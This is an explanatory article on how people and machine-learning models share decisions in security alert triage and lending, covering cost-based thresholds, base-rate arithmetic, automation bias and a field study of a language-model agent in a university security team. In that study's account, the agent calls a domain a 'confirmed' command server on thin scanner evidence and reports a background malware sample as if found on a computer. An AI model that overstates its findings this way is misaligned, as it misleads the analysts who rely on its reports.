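# Human-machine teaming in machine-learning decisions, from cybersecurity to lending

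## How a model's score becomes a decision, and where people come in

In human-machine teaming, people and a computer system share a task. In machine-learning decisions, a model usually estimates how likely a case is to turn out badly, and an organisation chooses how much of the decision to leave to a person. Security teams work this way with intrusion alerts, card companies with suspicious payments, and lenders with loan applications. People and models tend to make different mistakes, so combining them might improve decisions. Whether the combination outperforms the model alone depends on the setting and has to be tested.

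In cybersecurity, the process might start when an employee's laptop logs in to a payroll server for the first time, at three in the morning. Detection software raises an alert, which goes to the company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems and investigates alerts. A program turns the alert into a row of data: its type and severity, the two machines, the hour, what analysts did with similar alerts, and how much the server matters to the business. A model uses that row to compute a score of 0.02, an estimated 2% chance of a real attack. The alert joins the queue of a junior analyst, who does the triage, which means taking a first look and deciding whether to close the alert or investigate further.

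Someone applies to a bank for a car loan. The application form and credit file provide another row of data: amount, term, savings, years in the job, and repayment record. The model estimates a 7% chance of default. Because the bank's limit is 10%, its software approves the loan without anyone at the bank reading the form.

### From past cases to a score

Both models are classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to tell two classes apart, here the harmless and the bad. Training starts from a table in which each row is an old case and one column holds the outcome. The German credit dataset, a standard teaching example, has 20 facts about each of 1,000 past applicants, of whom 700 were good risks and 300 bad. A common method for such tables is to build decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions (is the term longer than two years? does the applicant have savings?) that sort people into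 groups with different shares of defaulters. One tree sorts them crudely, so gradient boosting adds a second to correct the errors of the first, a third to correct what remains, and so on, often for a hundred rounds or more. The score is the sum of all the trees' outputs, converted to a number between 0 and 1. In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) find that tree methods are common for alerts too, and that deep neural networks offered little extra there unless the data had a sequence or network structure.

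The outcome column can have missing or wrong entries. A lender learns whether a loan defaults only if it makes the loan, so it has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected. For security alerts, Ndichu and colleagues report that the labels are commonly analysts' past triage decisions. A model trained on these labels learns to imitate the analysts, and an intrusion they wrongly dismissed is recorded as harmless.

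If a model is calibrated, about seven in every hundred applicants with a score of 0.07 will default. Many scores only rank people. The three-digit credit score is one of them, so a lender has to look up the default rates that go with it. *Credit Scores* (2024) reports a default rate of 6% for "prime" borrowers and 44% for "subprime" ones, then compares these categories with those of a machine-learning model. Among borrowers with a subprime credit score, those whom the model rated "near prime" defaulted at a rate of 17%, against 48% for those whom it also rated subprime. A person's score depends on the model and the data behind it, so no single score is the true one.

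### From a score to a decision

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, the score at which the action changes. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case flagged as bad, such as a benign alert that wastes an analyst's time or a good applicant who is refused. A false negative is a bad case let through, such as a missed intrusion or an approved loan that defaults. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind does.

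For a loan the arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability of default, G the profit on a repaid loan and L the loss on a default. Refusing earns nothing. Approving earns G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so the lender should approve when

(1 − p) × G − p × L > 0, which is the same as p < G/(G + L).

With G = 1,000 and L = 9,000, the cut-off is 1,000/10,000, or 10%. The applicant at 7% brings an expected profit of 930 − 630 = 300. An applicant at 12% brings 880 − 1,080 = −200, so the bank refuses, even though the odds of repayment are better than seven to one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the standard reference for this formula, notes that it can likewise be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

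Alerts follow the same rule with the signs turned round. The team should investigate when the probability of an attack exceeds the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs. Suppose that a false alarm wastes 50 in analyst time and a missed intrusion costs 500,000. The threshold is then about 0.01%, and the 2% login is far above it. (Real attacks are so rare among alerts that a threshold this low brings in a great many false alarms, a problem that intrusion detection ran into early.)

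By default, most classifiers set the decision threshold at 0.5, which treats both errors as equally bad, whatever those errors actually cost. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page from the manual of a widely used programming library, shows the effect on the German credit data, where approving a bad applicant counts as 5 and refusing a good one as 1. On the 250 applicants held back for testing, the default threshold produced a total cost of 232. Refusing all 250 would have cost 175, one for each good applicant, so the lender would have done better to make no loans. A search for the threshold with the lowest cost reduced the total to 134 without changing the underlying model.

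That search found a threshold of 0.02, while the formula gives 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17. A gap this large suggests that the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, though some of it may be noise because there were only 750 training cases. *To do or not to do* (2021) states that the cost-based threshold requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank the cases.

The costs also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing an honest one costs $20, approving an honest one earns 2% of its amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment once the chance of fraud passes 23%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%. In lending, a bank that refuses one applicant can lend the money to another, so *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) adjusts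 the cost of a refusal for what the average replacement would bring in. All of these are judgements about the business that a person has to make, so people first come in well before anyone reviews a case.

### Four divisions of labour

Once there is a score and a threshold, an organisation can split the remaining work in roughly four ways.

| Who does what | The login alert | The car loan |
|---|---|---|
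| The system decides everything | Software closes the alert or cuts the laptop off | Software approves or refuses |
| The system decides the extremes, people take the middle | Software closes clear false alarms and blocks clear attacks; an analyst gets the rest | Software handles very low and very high risks; an underwriter, who assesses applications for the lender, gets the rest |
| The system advises, a person decides | An analyst sees a score and a proposed action | A loan officer sees a score and a proposed decision |
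| The system only gathers evidence | Software collects the login history and related alerts | Software assembles the credit file and income records |

The top row is automation, in which the system decides each case itself and acts on the decision. The bottom two rows are augmentation, in which the system supplies a score, evidence or advice and a person decides. The second row contains both.

Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, divide the range more finely, into five levels. At Level 0, analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand. At Level 1, software ranks the alerts and suggests actions. At Level 2, it prepares a response, such as isolating an infected machine, but waits for an analyst's approval before acting on a critical server. At Level 3, it deletes phishing emails and isolates machines on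 its own, and brings in an analyst only for uncertain or novel patterns. At Level 4, people audit the results and set policy. Levels 1 and 2 both count as augmentation, but an analyst at Level 1 has to investigate the alert, while one at Level 2 can approve the response after a glance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, had already warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

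The middle range of scores in the second row is the review band. Machine-learning researchers call this idea classification with rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates a simple version, in which the model leaves cases in a zone around its decision boundary undecided and a single setting determines the zone's width.

Suppose that G = 1,000 and L = 9,000, as before, that a review costs 50, and that the reviewer approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 40% of those who would default. Sending an applicant to review then earns 750 − 4,400p on average, compared with 1,000 − 10,000p for approving without review and nothing for refusing. Review is the best of the three for default probabilities between about 4.5% and 17%, so the review band should cover that range. If the reviewer instead approved half of each group, there would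 be no band, because the decisions would be no better than random and the review would never recover its cost. A model's uncertainty is therefore by itself a poor reason to call in a person, since the reviewer also has to know something that the score leaves out.

Some experimental evidence supports splitting cases between people and AI by difficulty. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) modelled how best to use limited human time and checked their model against data from people classifying images with and without AI support. In the best arrangement, the AI classified the easier images alone, people classified the harder ones without AI, and people had the AI's help on images where the two performed about equally. In the usual review band, by contrast, the reviewer sees the model's score on the cases that are hardest for the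 model.

A single workflow can also alternate between automation and augmentation. *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) describes hiring at the bank JP Morgan Chase, where experienced personnel managers spent a year working with a system to find predictors of job performance and remove the biased ones. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates, while managers kept the final selection. Raisch and Krakowski expect such divisions of work to be temporary. If the bank starts to need people with data-science skills, for example, its records of past employees become a poor guide, and managers have to return to assessing candidates.

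### Two ways to misuse a score

Automation bias means accepting a system's output when one's own evidence should have raised doubt. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved performance overall, but experts dropped a correct estimate for a wrong one after bad advice at a rate of about 7%. Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

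Algorithm aversion is the opposite error: people reject or discount a system's output even though it is more accurate than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that aversion is often stronger among experts in a field. This is a problem because experts do most of the reviewing.

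A more accurate model does not eliminate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An override, a decision that departs from the model's recommendation, is not always a sign of aversion. An analyst who knows that the payroll team was working late has good reason to close the login alert whatever its score. Only the outcomes can show whether a set of overrides came from knowledge or distrust.

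The choice of comparison therefore matters. Suppose loan officers alone decide 80 cases in 100 correctly, the model alone 90, and the officers with the model's advice 86. A trial that compares officers with and without the model will report a gain of six, but the lender would gain another four by leaving the officers out. Each case that follows is therefore tested by comparing the joint result with both the model alone and the person alone, weighting errors by the harm they cause where that is known. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use the word complementarity for a pair that beats both, a notion that has been formalized. They also point out that nobody can run the test until the true outcomes are known. Lenders normally never learn whether a refused loan would have been repaid.

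## Intrusion detection: why anomaly detectors still needed analysts

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic, or the logs of machines on the network, and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. A signature detector looks for patterns that security staff already know to be malicious, such as a string of bytes from a particular piece of malware. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. Signatures can catch only attacks that someone has already described. Researchers have pursued anomaly detection since the 1980s because a new attack may still look unusual, but most operators stayed with signatures.

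### Learning what is normal

A simple anomaly detector measures how much data passes in each session (one exchange between two machines) and how long the session lasts. Plotted as points, a few weeks of sessions form clusters, with small, quick web page loads in one corner and large, slow nightly backups in another. The detector fits a probability distribution to these points, which gives a density for every combination of volume and duration. The lower the density where a new session falls, the higher its anomaly score, and the detector raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

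Suppose a laptop sends five gigabytes to an address abroad over six hours. Almost no past session combines that size and duration, though neither is extreme on its own, since backups are larger and some remote-desktop sessions last all day. Real detectors flag unusual combinations like this one across dozens of measurements.

An inherent weakness of anomaly detection is that it defines "normal" as whatever happened during training. The activity of an intruder who was already inside therefore counts as normal, and a patient intruder can shift the definition a little at a time.

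### Why operators rarely used them

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why anomaly detection was so heavily researched but so little used. Machine learning was already succeeding at product recommendations, spam filtering and reading printed text, but they argued that intrusion detection is a harder kind of problem. A spam filter trains on many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, then decides which a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector has good examples only of normal traffic, and has to assume that anything unlike them is an attack. This is the "closed world" assumption of the title, and it is a poor one on a network where harmless new activity appears every day.

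Errors are also more harmful in intrusion detection than in almost any other use of machine learning. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alert takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed intrusion can compromise a whole organisation.

### The base-rate arithmetic

It had been clear for a decade that intrusion detectors had little room for false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson described a hypothetical site with a few dozen machines that log 1,000,000 records a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 of the million records are malicious, a base rate of 0.002%.

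Give this site a detector that flags 99% of malicious records and only 0.1% of harmless ones. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

share of alerts that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The detector flags 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 malicious records and 0.001 × 999,980 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of its alerts are real. For half the alerts to be real, it would have to flag only 19.8 harmless records. That requires a false-positive rate of 19.8/999,980, or about 0.002%, which is one-fiftieth of the current 0.1%.

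| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. Going from 99% to 100% adds an average of one real alert every five days. Axelsson calculated that, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, a fall in the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers the share of alerts that are real only from 66% to 58%. Accuracy, the share of all records classified correctly, is misleading here because a detector that never raises an alert is 99.998% accurate.

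The previous section's cost rule put the break-even point at about 0.01%, so an alert with a 2% chance of being real is well worth investigating. But the rule applies only if an analyst is free to investigate and checks the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. At five minutes each, 1,020 alerts take 85 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven analysts, while Axelsson's hypothetical site had one security officer, who probably had other duties.

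Axelsson expected that officer to stop believing the alerts long before running out of time to check them. The evidence came from power stations, paper mills and large ships, where operators seemed to lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Axelsson acknowledged that nobody had run such an experiment in computer security, so the standard of one false alarm for every real one is borrowed from those industries. In the published tests that Axelsson compared, every result classed as anomaly detection had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high to meet that standard, though the best signature detector came close.

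### Varied traffic and poor tests

Sommer and Paxson pointed out that normal traffic is irregular, which makes a false-positive rate of 0.002% harder to reach. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications all vary widely within minutes or hours for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as a software update, a department's move to a new video service or a misconfigured printer. Averaging over longer periods smooths out both these swings and short attacks.

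Researchers also could not easily tell how well a detector would work. Organisations seldom release their network traffic, because it contains private communications and shows how their networks are built. Simulated traffic lacks the oddities that cause false alarms. Much of the field was still testing on simulated data from 1998 and 1999, sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, because nothing better was available. Axelsson suspected that those tests made detectors look better than they were. Detection rates fell sharply on new attacks while false-alarm rates barely changed, perhaps because the organisers had changed the attacks between training and testing but not the background traffic. Axelsson could not get the data to check this, because of American export restrictions.

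### The semantic gap

Even if all of that were solved, and the detector flagged the laptop's six-hour upload and almost nothing else, the analyst would know only that the session was improbable. The analyst would still have to decide whether somebody was stealing data, and so whether to cut the laptop off. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. The detector identifies unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack, what kind, and on which machine.

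Some of the missing information is not in the traffic. Heavy file-sharing may be routine at a university and a sacking offence at a bank, so the same session can be harmless or serious depending on local policy. Sommer and Paxson therefore advised researchers to aim each detector at one well-understood threat, and to work out why it flags particular activity before trusting the score. The point about local policy is the strongest part of their argument, because more data and better models would do little to address it. It also explains why it was hard to remove the analyst, who had to interpret what the detector flagged.

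### What analysts mean by a false positive

Interviews with working analysts suggest that the gap is wide even for signature detectors. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. Of the survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Eighteen agreed that detection and first analysis need a human in the loop. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. Survey respondents' figures varied. One also found a single real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, but another found 50 in 200.

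Part of the disagreement comes from the term. The interviewees separated false alarms, where no security-related event took place, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the rule matches what it was written to match but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, many companies knowingly run old versions of Java, and a rule that looks for vulnerable versions fires on all of them. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, which is also the name of a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack.

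Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers. If so, the base-rate table above describes only part of the problem. A better detector can reduce false alarms, but it will still flag an old version of Java for as long as it is installed. Somebody has to know the organisation to dismiss such an alert safely. One team investigated a large flow of data to an outside company before learning that their customer had just bought that company. Another learned to expect silence on Fridays from a client in a country with a different working week. A third investigated a flood of unfamiliar traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

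From the interviews the authors drew five properties of a usable alert:

- It is reliable: it rests on features that do not change from week to week, as malware's internet addresses do, and it targets a specific behaviour.
- It is explainable. Analysts complained of commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and kept the detection logic secret.
- It is analytical, in that it helps analysts to ask their own questions, such as which processes were running on the server at the time.
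- It is contextual, and comes with facts about the machine, the network and the business.
- It is transferable, meaning that staff can adapt the detector to the site it protects.

The study did not test whether alerts built on these recommendations lead to better decisions. Its sample is also skewed, because the authors recruited through their own contacts, most participants worked in Britain, and five of the seven SOCs monitored other companies' networks for a fee. Analysts at those five have a reason to report every suspicion, since a missed attack can bring a fine. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine-learning tools at all, so the complaints are mainly about signatures and hand-written rules.

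Frequent harmless alerts can make people miss a real one. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. The company's new detection tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alert to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Most SOCs do the same, according to the study, because they do not trust automatic decisions that might interrupt the business.

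### What the operator needs to see

In *Machine Learning for Computer Security Detection Systems*, a practical guide from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Beaugnon and Chifflier set out similar requirements from the builder's perspective. Operators need to know why an alert fired so they can judge how serious it is and discard it if it is false. In the guide's approach, administrators also sort malicious behaviour into families so that each alert carries a label, and the model outputs a probability so that operators can start with the most likely cases. A list of feature values can be hard to read, so ANSSI's own labelling tool lets a team add a display suited to the problem, with links to outside information.

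The administrators who install a detector have to understand it as well, and the guide says they will not deploy a black box. Its advice is to begin with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A positive weight pushes the verdict towards malicious and a negative one towards benign, so anyone can see what drove an alert. A team should move on to something more complex only if the linear model performs badly. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, show which features matter overall but make a single alert hard to explain. (Whether lists of influential features improve a reviewer's decisions is a separate question, which researchers have tested in fraud review.)

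A readable model also helps people catch its mistakes. Suppose every malicious PDF in the training data contains JavaScript, a programming language that documents can carry, and none of the harmless ones do. The model will learn to treat JavaScript as a sign of malice. It will do well in testing, then raise false alarms over ordinary documents once in use. An administrator who sees a huge weight on "contains JavaScript" can spot the fault before the model is put into use.

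Beaugnon and Chifflier also prefer to judge detectors by the false discovery rate, the share of alerts that are false, rather than the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that set off an alert. Nobody can calculate the false-positive rate in a live system, because the number of harmless cases is unknown. It can also be low when most alerts are false. If 10 of 10,000 files are malicious, a detector that catches eight of them and wrongly flags ten harmless files has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its false discovery rate is 10/18, so operators spend more than half of their reviewing effort on false alerts.

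### AI2: analysts' verdicts as training data

If analysts have to interpret anomaly scores, a system could save their verdicts and learn from them. *AI 2* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that does this in a daily loop, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the security company PatternEx.

1. The system turns the raw logs into 24 measurements for each user, covering the past 24 hours. Examples are the number of successful logins, the money spent and the shortest time from login to checkout.
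2. Three anomaly detectors score each user. One estimates how rare the combination of measurements is. The other two compress the measurements and then reconstruct them, which works well for ordinary users and badly for those who break the usual pattern. The system converts the three scores to probabilities and averages them.
3. If analysts have already labelled some cases, a random forest trained on those labels gives each user a second score, for resemblance to known attacks.
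4. The system fills the analyst's daily quota of k cases, taking half from the top of the anomaly ranking and half from the top of the random forest's.
5. The analyst marks each case as normal or as a particular type of attack.
6. The system adds the new labels to the old ones, retrains its models and uses them the next day.

The random forest fills half of the quota with cases like those analysts have already confirmed. The anomaly ranking fills the other half, so analysts also keep seeing unfamiliar cases.

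The authors ran the loop on three months of logs from one web platform. The logs had 3.6 billion lines and included 318 known attacks that could be tied to individual users. With a quota of 100 cases a day, anomaly detection alone found 42 of the attacks. AI2 found 143 when it started without any labels, and 211 when it started with 28 days of old labels. In the first week, when it had no labels to learn from, AI2 did no better than anomaly detection. Its advantage appeared later, which is good evidence that the labels were responsible.

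The paper's most favorable comparison comes from only the twelfth and last week, when AI2 detected 33 of 38 attacks (86.8%) with a quota of 200 cases a day and anomaly detection caught 3 (7.9%). Anomaly detection did badly that week, after catching 39% in two earlier weeks. Over the whole period, the weekly results at that quota add up to 190 attacks for AI2 and 71 for anomaly detection. AI2 therefore caught 2.7 times as many attacks overall, compared with 11 times as many in the last week. The fivefold cut in false positives compares AI2 at 200 cases a day with anomaly detection at 1,000. At equal quotas, the two produce almost the same number of false positives, because each fills its quota and nearly all the cases in it are harmless.

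An analyst who reviews 100 cases a day for twelve weeks sees 8,400. If 143 of them are attacks, attacks make up 1.7% of the queue, slightly less than in the worked example above. AI2 also had an easier task than Axelsson's detector, since around one user in a thousand was malicious, compared with one record in 50,000. Feedback more than tripled the number of attacks the analyst found in the same number of cases, but most cases in the queue were still not worth opening.

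The test was also a simulation on recorded data. It treated unreported attacks as legitimate activity and did not measure the analysts' time or mistakes. Most of the attacks were ones that target shops, such as account takeovers, purchases with stolen cards and abuse of promotional codes, so the results may not carry over to an intruder moving quietly through a company network. Model and analyst together beat one kind of model alone, but the test did not compare them with an analyst working without the system.

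Any such loop has a flaw that Beaugnon and Chifflier identified. Operators inspect only the alerts, so an attack that never triggers one is never labeled, and the retrained model continues to miss it. AI2's anomaly ranking reduces the problem, but an attack that looks neither unusual nor similar to known attacks is still left out of both halves of the review quota.

### What has changed since

Detectors have improved, but attacks are still rare compared with normal traffic. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026) reports that a detector combining two kinds of neural network found about 98.8% of attacks in a public dataset from 2018, with a false-positive rate of about 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for a random forest. The paper calculates that on a network with 50,000 traffic flows an hour, false alerts would fall from 2,750 an hour to 1,000. It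 presents this as the difference between an overwhelmed team and one that can function, which is hard to accept because 1,000 an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. At Axelsson's base rate, a 2.0% false-positive rate is about a thousand times too high for half of the alerts to be real.

Field data are no more encouraging. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to a true attack, even though detectors had already picked them out as suspicious. At the costs assumed earlier, the average alert in that queue would barely be worth the time it takes to open.

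Testing is still a weak point too. *ConCap* (2025) attributes the industry's doubts about published results to poor test data, a problem researchers have known about since at least 2010. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) repeated typical experiments on popular public datasets under progressively stricter conditions, and found a substantial gap between the published results and the detectors' performance under more realistic assumptions. A low false-alarm rate means little unless the same detector, at the same threshold, also catches attacks, so *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) calls for reporting the two rates together. Evidence is also limited for tools that screen alerts after detection. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small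 subset came from working SOCs.

The semantic gap can also affect analysts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own systems and asked whether each pointed to a true security problem and why. The employees answered correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample is small and comes from a single SOC, but the result complicates the assumption that analysts know what an alert means. Designers of assistants for analysts, including the language-model tools that SOCs are now trying, need to account for it.

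An analyst acts as a second detector, with their own error rates. Suppose an analyst correctly judges 83% of both real and false alerts in a queue of 20 real and 1,000 false ones. The analyst would escalate about 17 real alerts and 170 false ones, raising the share of real alerts from 2% to about 9%. But they would also dismiss about three real attacks as harmless, and a system that retrains on analysts' verdicts would then use those three as examples of normal behaviour.

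## An AI assistant in a university security team

Before analysts can decide whether an alert is a real intrusion, they have to collect the facts about it, which takes most of the time. At the SOC of one large university, this meant copying an address from one browser tab, pasting it into another, waiting for a result and taking the result to a third. Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an attempt to have software collect the facts while people still make the decision. They built an agent, a program in which a language model selects which tools to call and in what order, and analysts used it on live alerts.

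### Building the agent from inside the SOC

Two doctoral students joined the SOC as junior analysts and worked regular shifts during 14 months of fieldwork. Their colleagues were two managers, two full-time analysts and, at any time, 10 to 20 students who each worked 10 to 20 hours a week. The researchers noted where the work slowed down, built the agent around the routine they had learned, and tried it on their own tickets. A ticket is the record of an alert, which an analyst closes by filing a written report. For the last four months, analysts whom the managers considered experienced enough to catch the agent's mistakes could choose to use it.

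The agent's tools are read-only. It can fetch a ticket, search logs or look up an address's reputation, but it cannot close a ticket, disable an account or block traffic, so a bad run wastes time but changes nothing in the university's systems. The language models run on a machine inside the SOC, so people's names and internal addresses never leave the network. This limits the agent to fairly small models, mostly GLM-4.7-Flash.

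The agent fits the bottom two rows of the four divisions of labour described at the start, because it gathers the evidence and also proposes a verdict and an action.

### One ticket, from alert to closure

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, an earlier paper on the project by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, traces a real ticket from 19 November 2025. A detection rule had matched traffic between a university address and an outside machine. According to the rule, the likely cause was SteamCleanup, a backdoor (malware that gives an attacker remote access), in contact with the domain rt-guard.com. The agent then took six steps.

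1. It searched the network logs for traffic between the two addresses and found some.
2. It looked up the domain and the outside address on VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many security scanners. Of 95 scanners, 17 flagged the domain and none flagged the address.
3. It searched a second set of logs for the internal address behind the university's public one.
4. Devices on the network borrow their addresses for a limited time, so it checked which device held that internal address when the alert fired. This gave a hardware identifier and a device name.
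5. It looked the device up in the university's directory and found a Windows computer and its owner's name.
6. It wrote a report, which concluded that the computer was probably compromised and recommended isolating it and blocking the domain or address.

The first five steps produced facts that anyone with access to the same systems can check, but the sixth added a judgement. The report called the domain a "confirmed" command server for the malware, a strong word given that 78 of the 95 scanners had not flagged it. An analyst could accept the result of every lookup and still want more evidence before cutting off somebody's computer.

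That trace ends with the agent's report. In the later deployment, an analyst read the agent's draft and could also see each query and its raw result. The analyst could ask a follow-up question, supply a missing fact, start again, or ignore the draft and investigate by hand. To close the ticket, the analyst filed a final report and took responsibility for it.

On another early ticket, the agent reached the wrong verdict even though it had access to the right evidence. The alert was for a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a request to a website. The agent relied on the alert's label and some VirusTotal detections, classified the request as malicious and recommended isolating the web server. One of the researchers, working as the analyst, told it to examine the traffic. The request was for a picture with "Reverse(1)" in its filename, and the rule was meant to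 detect the database function REVERSE. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

### What analysts kept and what they cut

The deployment data cover 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts contributed, but three handled 100 of the tickets. For each ticket, the researchers scored how much wording the agent's draft shared with the report the analyst filed. A report written from scratch still scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and devices.

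Analysts reused the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), filing it essentially verbatim on 35 and using part of it on 63. The median similarity score was 96.7%. Banstola and colleagues describe a nearly binary choice in which analysts either took a draft almost whole or discarded it. The scores mostly support this, since 59 tickets scored at least 95% and 28 scored below 75%. But analysts condensed, rewrote or reframed 20 of the drafts, so about a fifth of the tickets involved substantial editing.

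Analysts accepted the agent's judgement less often. They kept its verdict on 72 tickets (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). The second figure overstates how often they accepted advice to act, because drafts with a benign verdict recommended no action and left analysts nothing to reject. Analysts struck out the recommendation in 34 of the 70 drafts with an uncertain or malicious verdict, almost half. The paper's counts combine as follows.

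| Agent's verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 tickets) | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts who deleted the recommendation still kept nearly all the remaining text, with a median similarity of 94.2%, compared with 97.2% for those who kept the recommendation. They often pasted in the whole investigation and then deleted the closing lines that proposed an action.

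An analyst can therefore keep the agent's evidence without accepting its judgement. The analyst can check a log to see whether a particular laptop contacted a particular domain. The right response depends on how much harm an interruption would cause, what the university allows, and what has already happened. On two tickets the analyst agreed that the activity was malicious but removed the recommendation, because someone had already disabled the account or the firewall had already dropped the traffic. A manager who looked only at the amount of reused text would overestimate how far analysts trusted the agent's conclusions.

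The two verdicts conflicted outright on seven tickets. Each time, the agent had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. The agent made a clear mistake on one of them. A Windows computer had contacted a public service that tells users their internet address. Some malware also contacts such services, and the alert linked to a sample as background reading. The agent reported the sample as though someone had found it on the computer.

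The other six could reasonably have been judged either way. In four of them, the firewall had already dropped incoming traffic that matched a malware signature. The agent gave more weight to the signature, while the analysts closed the tickets because nothing had got through. Part of this disagreement may come from the word "benign", which analysts seem to have used both for harmless activity and for attacks that needed no response.

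### Correct results that analysts would not use

At first, the agent reported the results of its lookups as text. Analysts would not accept the text, even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating every query by hand, which defeated the purpose of the agent. In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three tickets.

Analysts told the researchers that they always attached screenshots of the VirusTotal page or the log search to their own reports, so the researchers added a browser that opens the page behind each lookup and takes a screenshot. Between 28 May, when the first ticket with these screenshots came, and the end of July, analysts ran 105 tickets through the agent and kept at least some of its screenshots on 95. The agent's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four weeks measured.

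Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to verifiability, which they distinguish from accuracy. A result is accurate if it is true, and verifiable if the analyst can confirm it without redoing the work. A language model can write that 17 scanners flagged a domain whether or not any lookup returned that number, and the sentence looks the same in both cases. The screenshot comes from the browser, and the text-only model had no means of producing an image. Other research also suggests that the effort of checking matters. According to the review of earlier work in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. (Experiments in fraud review have tested explanations under more controlled conditions.)

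The paper acknowledges that three tickets are too few for a before-and-after comparison. The median similarity score rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but one or two unusual tickets could have produced the first figure. The screenshots made the text easier to check, and reviewers also expected them, so a draft without them was unfinished. Analysts may have taken up the agent partly because it now produced complete drafts.

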